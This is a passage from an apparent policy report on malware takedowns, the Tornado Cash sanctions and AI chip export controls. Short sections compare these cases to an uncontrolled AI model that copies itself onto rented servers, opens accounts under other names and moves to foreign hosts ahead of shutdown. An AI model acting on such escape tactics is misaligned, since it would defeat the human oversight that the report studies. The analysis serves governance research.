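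The government's best answer is that a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang is already inside these machines. The operations have also been narrow. The FBI tested its commands in advance, and the Justice Department says that the router operation did not collect the content of users' communications. No serious damage from any of the operations has become public. But these safeguards worked because investigators knew exactly which program they were looking for and how it would respond to their commands. They would be harder to maintain against a program that changed its own code or that nobody fully understood.

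### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, European and North American police have run a continuing campaign, Operation Endgame, against the programs that give ransomware gangs their first access to a victim. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinate it. The main phases so far are these:

| Phase | Some of the targets | Servers | Domain names |
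|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Trickbot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee | over 100 | over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, Trickbot, DanaBot | about 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 |

Some malware returns after a takedown. Authorities targeted Trickbot in 2024 and again in 2025, and they targeted Qakbot less than two years after the FBI had uninstalled it. DanaBot was back within six months. After the June 2026 phase, Dutch police watched for new StealC servers. Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* reports that by November the authorities had taken down another 102, of which the Dutch took down 80. This is closer to routine maintenance than to a permanent fix, and the police seem to accept that.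 Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* states that the 2025 phase targeted successor groups that had appeared since the first takedowns.

The campaign has also done more cleanup than most earlier ones. In June 2026 the authorities removed SocGholish from 14,971 infected websites, including those of restaurants and car repair shops, and in November they cleaned another 681 that were spreading Gootloader. They pass stolen passwords to free services that let people check whether criminals have their data. Police used a database seized in 2024 to identify customers of the Smokeloader botnet, then arrested some and questioned others. The operation's website uses Russian to taunt people whom police cannot arrest, and the threat of exposure may deter them.

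### Treaties and the states that shelter operators

An operation of this kind needs courts and police in several countries to act in the same week. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes how the agency brought the authorities together to plan the June phase and kept a communication channel open between them while it ran. Much of the legal basis comes from the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001. About 80 states have joined it, including the United States and Japan.

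Members of the Budapest Convention must make hacking and spreading malware crimes. They must be able to order a company to preserve data quickly, before a formal request for them arrives, and they keep a contact point open day and night. A member may refuse a request that it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security. Police may access data stored in another member's territory without asking that state only if the data are public or someone with lawful authority over them consents, and the convention gives police no right to delete anything there.

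Russia never joined and objected to even this limited access. It promoted a United Nations treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Around 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The convention takes effect after 40 ratifications.

The UN convention could extend cooperation to many countries outside the Budapest system. It also covers the exchange of electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that a government that imprisons its critics could use the treaty to request data about them. They also fear that the treaty does too little to protect security researchers. A state may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political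 opinions. This safeguard is reasonable, but it works only if the state that receives the request is willing to use it.

Neither treaty can do much about a government that does not want to help. A state that refuses to extradite its own citizens is supposed to hand the case to its own prosecutors, but nobody can make them bring charges. The June 2026 phase of Endgame hit software linked to Evil Corp, a Russian gang. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that the gang leader's father-in-law, a former senior Russian intelligence officer, had used his influence to protect the group.

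Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, at Washington's request in January 2022, but the cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. China helped block Conficker in 2009, but American prosecutors say it was behind PlugX. Governments seem to cooperate much more against malware that threatens them too than against malware that serves them.

When a state shelters suspects, the police can seize servers and money elsewhere or wait for the suspects to travel. The main suspect behind the VenomRAT malware was arrested in Greece. But operators can also move their equipment. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious networks, found that the number of botnet command servers using Russia's .ru domain rose by 3,741 per cent in the second half of 2025, probably from a low base.

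### How long the results lasted

Successful operations usually reduced the number of infected machines for some months but rarely eradicated the malware. By the ordinary standards of policing this was often worthwhile, because each month without Emotet spared some companies a ransomware attack. The remaining infections were also fairly harmless. A million computers still carried Conficker in 2014, but without orders they did little except look for new machines to infect. A program that could choose its own next step would not need orders, so its remaining copies could do more harm.

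The malware in these cases could not devise new tactics, so people had to adapt it. Conficker's author took a few weeks to respond after defenders blocked its domain names, and Emotet's operators took almost ten months to return. In the meantime, defenders could study an unchanging program and use its features against it. An AI-driven worm that rewrote itself might leave them much less time.

Defenders were slow to stop even ordinary software when its design left them little to seize. The botnet Sality had operated since at least 2003, and its machines passed commands directly to each other instead of relying on a central server. Authorities in four countries and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it only in August 2026, when they used its own network to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the suspected Russian operators, as Martin (2026) describes in *Sality, one of the longest-running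 botnets, finally gets disrupted*. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner, who had helped take Conficker apart in 2009, called it the company's most complex botnet takeover.

Other operators have prepared for takedowns. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf, a botnet of mostly cheap television boxes that had reached 1.8 million devices, and in May Canadian police arrested its suspected leader. But Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026) reports that a new version had been running since February. It looks up its command server in a directory on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record shared by thousands of computers. It tries five public services in random order to read the entry, and if they all fail it uses an address on the anonymous Tor network. The police can still seize the server once they find it, but there is no registry they can order to remove the entry.

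## Sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program without an operator

Tornado Cash is a program stored on Ethereum, where Kimwolf's operators also keep an entry that no registry can delete. It hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. Since 2020 nobody, including the people who wrote it, has been able to change its core or switch it off. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on the sanctions list, which until then had named governments, companies and people.

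### How the program works

Every payment on Ethereum is public. Anyone can look up an address, which works like an account number, and see what it has received and sent. An employee who takes her salary in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, lets her employer see every payment she later makes from that address.

Suppose she sends exactly 1 ETH to Tornado Cash's 1-ETH pool. Her computer generates a secret number and sends a scrambled version of it with the deposit, which the program adds to a public list. Weeks later she asks the program to pay 1 ETH to a new address. She attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind some unused entry on the list without revealing which one. The program checks the proof and pays. If a thousand people have money in the pool, the withdrawal could belong to any of them. The pools accept only fixed amounts, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100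 ETH, because an unusual sum would be easy to trace to its owner.

The privacy depends on other people using the same pool, so somebody who used one alone would get none. Ethereum also charges a fee for each transaction, and if the employee sent money from her old address to the new one to cover it, she would reveal the link between them. Tornado Cash therefore lets outsiders called relayers submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep a small share of the money.

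The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction. Some smart contracts have an administrator who can alter them, and Tornado Cash's developers had this power at first. They gave it up in 2020 in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, according to the appeals court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). At least 20 contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable, and removing them now would require changing Ethereum itself.

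However, only the program's core lacks an operator. People still ran the websites that made the program easy to use, and relayers handled many withdrawals. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on some optional features.

### The sanctions and the companies that obeyed them

U.S. Treasury (2022) justified the sanctions by saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That seems to be roughly all the money that had passed through the program. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked about $1.5 billion of it to crime. But some of the crimes were very serious. The Treasury's total included more than $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers, had taken in a single theft.

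The Treasury also complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls. The developers had added a filter to their website that spring to block sanctioned addresses, but anyone could bypass the website, and by then nobody could add a filter to the pools.

The sanctions prohibited Americans, and anyone in the United States, from dealing with the listed addresses. Officials had no way to stop the pools, but they could punish Americans who used them or provided services to them. Because officials can penalise a company for breaking American sanctions by accident, companies tend to be cautious. Within hours GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed the Tornado Cash code and suspended several contributors' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline,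 some exchanges blocked payments connected with the pools, and companies that pass users' transactions to Ethereum refused to forward those involving the pools.

GitHub had gone further than the law required. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could publish and study the code as long as they did not use it for prohibited transactions, and GitHub restored much of it. The removal had little practical effect because the working program was on Ethereum. Fortune (2022) pointed out on the day of the sanctions that anyone could also alter the open code and release it under a new name, although a new mixer would need time to attract many users.

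No one can refuse a payment on Ethereum. After the sanctions were announced, a prankster used Tornado Cash to send small sums to celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. On a strict reading of the sanctions, receiving the money put them in breach.

### How far use fell

The most careful figures come from *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors. The paper compares the program's activity on Ethereum before and after the announcement, using data up to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses using the program also fell and stayed low.

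The amount of money in the pools recovered much better. After a rush of withdrawals, deposits slowly built up again, and every pool except the 100-ETH one held more on average than before the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the program still worked as a privacy tool, though with fewer users to hide among. Some of the balance may have belonged to Americans who did not dare withdraw it because they legally needed a licence to do so.

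Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, give a bleaker account. They studied Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025 and report that activity on all three fell by more than 90 per cent within a month. But they put average deposits on Ethereum before the sanctions at more than 3,800 a week, which would mean about half a million by August 2022, while the counts in their table add up to only about 202,000 for the entire period to June 2025. They also write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking, but subtracting withdrawals from deposits in the same table leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. The New York figures are therefore a better guide to the size of the fall, at least on Ethereum.

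A drop of about 70 per cent is large for a program that the government could not shut down. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports a similar early estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis, that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the first 30 days of sanctions.

By contrast, Chainalysis found that average monthly inflows to Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that the Treasury had sanctioned four months before Tornado Cash, more than doubled after the sanctions. Garantex had managers who could have obeyed an order, but its customers and banks were largely beyond American reach. Having an operator evidently matters less than whether the people and companies around the target fear the government that issues the order.

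The sanctions were less successful against the users they were aimed at. The Lazarus Group moved much of its laundering to Sinbad, a mixer with an operator, but returned to Tornado Cash after police from several countries seized Sinbad in November 2023. United Nations monitors reported that North Korea laundered $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024. That August, Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) described the sanctions' results as mixed.

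Meanwhile, people with ordinary reasons for privacy lost a tool. Tyler Almeida, one of the Americans who later sued, had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers.

### The people who process transactions

A payment to Tornado Cash takes effect only when it is included in a block, a batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its records every 12 seconds. Specialised firms called builders usually assemble the blocks, and a randomly chosen participant, the proposer, picks one to add. If all builders and proposers refused Tornado Cash transactions, the program would be useless even though its code remained in place.

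Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. Block builders reacted more to the courts than to the sanctions themselves. When a district judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders began excluding these transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that included them.

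Proposers hardly changed their behaviour. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that the two largest proposers, with about 40 per cent of blocks between them, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. These blocks paid 15 to 23 per cent less in fees than others, so money does not explain the choice. The economists think these proposers value resistance to censorship for its own sake.

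A partial boycott at this level does little more than delay transactions. If nine blocks in ten excluded Tornado Cash, a user would wait about two minutes on average instead of 12 seconds. One willing builder is enough, just as one unblocked domain name was enough for Conficker's author. Still, the system depended on very few firms. From August 2023, one company, Titan Builder, supplied nearly all the blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions that the two largest proposers accepted, so pressure on that company might have achieved more than the sanctions did.

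### Code that nobody owns

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, paid for the lawsuit, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. They lost in the district court but won on appeal on 26 November 2024.

A 1977 law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the dispute depended on whether the unchangeable pools count as property. Willett, writing for three judges, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others away from it. Since nobody can keep anyone away from the pools, he concluded that they are not property. The Treasury's rules also count contracts and services as property, but a contract needs two parties, and the pools have nobody on the other side. The judges considered the pools a tool for providing a service rather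 than a service.

The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can empty or unplug it. The developers of Tornado Cash could do neither to the pools, even if they wanted to keep North Korea out.

The ruling still left the government room to act. It concerned only the unchangeable contracts and one statute, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction. The judges acknowledged the dangers of leaving such technology outside the sanctions power and said that Congress could change the law. But under the law as it stood, developers could shield a program from these sanctions by giving up their own power to stop it, which gave them an unfortunate incentive to do so.

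The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, after 31 months. It presented the removal as a matter of its own discretion and cited "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025). Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear rebound in use over the following three months, perhaps because a mixer that has lost users is less attractive to new ones.

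### The developers

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the three main developers, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He argued that he could not control what others did with the program. The judges answered that he and his colleagues were responsible for choosing to build it without safeguards. In February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his appeal.

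American prosecutors charged the other two, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Semenov has not stood trial, and Blockhead (2025) reports that he stayed on the sanctions list when the program came off it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree, after five days of deliberation, on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm on those two charges in October, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

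Storm asked the judge to acquit him on all counts. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes an April 2026 hearing at which his lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who use it. In their filings, they also argued that code is speech. Prosecutors replied that Storm had helped money launderers and profited from them. The judge ended the hearing without a ruling.

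By then, the government was taking inconsistent positions on mixers. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that in the same week as the retrial request, the Treasury told Congress that people can use mixers legitimately to protect their financial privacy.

### How far the likeness to uncontrolled AI goes

With an uncontrolled AI system, officials would again have to turn to the companies around it, but those companies would have more power. Keeping Tornado Cash available costs almost nothing, because Ethereum's computers would be running anyway. An AI model occupies costly chips whenever it works, and even one eight-chip server uses about as much electricity as eight American homes, which somebody has to supply. A cloud company that closes the account stops that copy at once. (Cutting off power, networks and chips on a large scale in an emergency is a much bigger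 undertaking.)

The law is also less of an obstacle. Even if nobody owned the AI system, somebody would own the server it ran on, and the reasoning in *Van Loon* would not stop a judge from letting the police seize the server.

Finding the server would be harder. The pools have fixed public addresses, so a company could comply by checking payments against a short list. A copy of an AI model on a rented server might look like any other customer's program, and it could open new accounts under other names. To recognise it, cloud companies might have to monitor what their customers run, which is much more intrusive than blocking a few dozen addresses.

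The sanctions also worked largely by frightening away law-abiding users, whose departure made the pools less private for everyone else. By contrast, each copy of an AI system could run just as well without the others, and a single careless or hostile supplier could keep it going.

The pools have worked the same way since 2020, so when websites closed or companies refused to forward transactions, people had to find alternatives. A capable AI system might do that itself, for example by moving to a host in a country that ignores American orders before its current host closes the account. Officials would then have much less time to act than the Treasury had.

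Prosecuting developers would not stop copies already running, but it could influence what developers release. Like the ceremony of 2020, publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. The Dutch judges held Pertsev responsible for building a program without safeguards, and a government could apply the same principle to AI. It would be better to specify the required safeguards before publication, since the program had been beyond anyone's control for four years by the time Pertsev was convicted.

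## Export controls on AI chips

Governments can also act when companies make and sell AI chips, long before an AI model reaches a cloud company's servers. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit how many advanced AI chips China gets. Its aim is to stay ahead of China, not to prevent uncontrolled AI. Still, the controls are the longest test so far of Sastry and colleagues' view of chips, and a government that wanted to limit training for safety reasons would need much the same licences, company records and inspections.

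### The supply chain

An AI chip passes through several industries before anyone can use it, and a government can intervene in each:

| Step | Main companies | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (US) | Refuse export licences and stop engineers from servicing machines |
| Design | Nvidia and AMD, with software from Cadence and Synopsys (all US) | Limit which chips they sell abroad and who gets the software |
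| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Make the factory check whose designs it is making |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Restrict sales to rival chip designers |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC and specialist firms, mostly in Asia | Make packagers check and report their customers |
| Servers | Super Micro and Dell (US), several Taiwanese firms | Make sellers vet buyers, and inspect deliveries |
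| Data centres | Cloud companies in many countries | License the renting of chips as well as their sale |

The AI chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers near its start. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips. Further down the chain, a finished server can go through several resellers in several countries, and each resale makes it harder to trace.

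The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the right to require a licence for goods that foreign factories make with American software or machines. In 2020 this rule forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the same claim to chipmaking machines built abroad, but exempted countries with similar controls of their own, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.

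American officials negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments because Russia can veto any addition to the Wassenaar lists. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and that September the Netherlands began requiring them for the most advanced machines of ASML's older type. But Chinese factories had already bought many machines of the older type, and can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes.

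Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on its own control list in June 2025. By then, chips had already got past the existing controls. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had been supplying similar chips to another Chinese company, Sophgo. Manufacturers cannot tell from a chip's design who will end up with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore set out further checks for chip manufacturers and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Since November 2026, they have needed a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved list or qualifies as "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify, so the rule immediately disrupts the business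 of Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

### Which chips China may buy

The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best products and kept selling them to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap and extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

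Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed but plenty of fast memory, making it poor for training and good for inference. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Trump administration required licences for them in April 2025. Nvidia announced in July that sales would resume, but Beijing soon told Chinese firms not to buy the chip, according to reports collected in AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

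The Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule was the American government's only attempt to put model weights under export control, and it was never enforced. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

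In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20, which his administration had blocked in April. Sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China remained prohibited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples and the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

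Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that US officials approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. A Commerce Department official said in July that very few had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments. In January, Chinese officials had told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Beijing's wish to protect its own chip industry probably kept out more H200s that year than the American rules did.

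### Smuggling

Researchers count different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

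Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal trade. It reduces this number to account for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is exposed. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. The median estimate is 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

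The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both use some of the same cases, and averaging them narrows the range more than their shared errors justify. The detection rate is also largely a guess, based in part on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The researchers consider anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and the first method's answer changes eightfold across that range.

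Customs records can help check estimates of chip smuggling without relying on detected cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in known smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, if all the servers carried AI chips. Such a large number through one route makes the bottom of the range look unlikely.

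The largest prosecution began on 19 March 2026, when American authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, he and two colleagues are alleged to have diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China. When an American officer came to a warehouse in December 2025 to check the servers, staff allegedly showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is still open. A week after the first arrests, the authorities arrested three more people over a separate order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Proven cases are much smaller, such as one in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

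Officials approved 879,000 H200 chips for sale to China in six months. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these chips would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could legally train a model without importing chips, by renting them in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22 per cent (cited in Mint, *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*).

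A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,832 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

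The rule came during a scandal over alleged ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the authorities had been investigating for more than two years whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. Huang left Nvidia and returned 11 days later. In early December he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling occurred and that no single company could stop it, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

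BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which the law firm WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also raises doubts about the rule's legal basis. BIS had previously told companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. A data centre that loses its main customers could use both facts in court.

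A Dubai data-centre operator that supplies Alibaba reacted the day after the rule took effect by giving up a $49 million land deal in Malaysia. But the rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, and ByteDance needs chips for both recommendations and frontier models. An inspector would need to know what the customer is running to tell the two uses apart. People in the industry also expect some small operators with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China instead of looking for new customers.

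### The gap in computing power

Despite these leaks, China remains far behind in hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's $6.4 billion data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. On Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill about eight such sites.

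Chip supply limits Horinger more than electricity does. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 170 megawatts would run over 130,000 H100s. Huawei's chips do only about 60 per cent as much work with the same power as the H100, which dates from 2022. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

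Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. On these figures, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

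Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that will eventually replace American suppliers. Huang said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind". He had a commercial interest in selling chips, and most of the organisations that estimate a large gap want stricter controls. The production figures support those organisations' estimates for the next few years, but they also show that the gap depends heavily on allied controls on machines and memory. The large gap in chips has produced a much smaller gap in models, which researchers in both countries put at roughly six months.

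### How far the smuggled chips would go

Suppose someone could use all 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates have been smuggled. The weights of a leading open-weight model take up about one terabyte, and they have to fit in the chips' memory with some room left for running the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for one copy. The other types of smuggled chip have about as much memory relative to their speed as the H100, or more.

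| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Copies of a one-terabyte model | 18,125 | 41,250 | 100,000 |
| Training runs on 100,000 chips at once | 2.9 | 6.6 | 16 |

Each copy could handle many requests at once. The upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model is 100,000 chips, so on paper the smuggled total is enough.

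In practice the chips are scattered. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips connected by fast links, usually at one site, but dealers told reporters about orders for 200 or 300. One of the largest documented orders, for an electrical appliance company, was for 2,400. A cluster of 2,400 chips would take more than ten years to do what a cluster of 100,000 does in three months, but it could immediately run 150 copies of the open-weight model.

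Splitting up the chip supply therefore hinders training much more than inference. This may be one reason the big Chinese companies preferred to rent chips in Malaysia, where they could find thousands in one building.

### The export control agency

BIS has to police this trade with a small staff. Its funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but the unit that reviews licences gained only one person, for a total of 218. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, also found that 9 per cent of positions were vacant and that the agency had no long-term staffing plan. Other departments that review licences told the auditors that BIS sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them.

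Running the Bureau of Industry and Security cost $191 million in 2024, less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Besides controlling chip exports, the agency controls exports to Russia, licenses exports of certain firearms and investigates imports for tariffs. According to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), each enforcement officer had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Nvidia alone had shipped seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, according to a company figure cited by Epoch AI.

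Inspections abroad depend on export control officers, who work at American embassies and visit buyers. Mint reports that there were only eight worldwide in 2025, one of them responsible for all of Southeast Asia. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that June that there were 12, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). He may have been counting vacant posts. The officers often arrange visits with the company in advance, which gives a smuggler time to set up dummy servers.

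Congress raised the agency's budget to $235 million for 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. In his July 2026 testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked to increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and officers abroad from 25 to 65. Fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler still described his enforcement staff as spread too thin and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Even 65 officers would have to rely on companies' records and on tips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, which would be a cheap way to get more tips.

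### Chips that report where they are

A chip that reported its own location could make many of these visits unnecessary. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its response with a key that only it holds. Because nothing travels faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip in Singapore can respond to a server in the same city within a millisecond or two. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler can only make it longer.

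Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. But it needs trusted servers near every permitted location, and someone who extracted the secret key could answer the servers from elsewhere. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, although a chip that stopped answering would at least give inspectors a lead.

The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, reports that by July the bill's supporters expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. Until Congress passes such a law, the checks are voluntary. The bill does not require a way to disable a chip, so a chip found in China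 would keep working.

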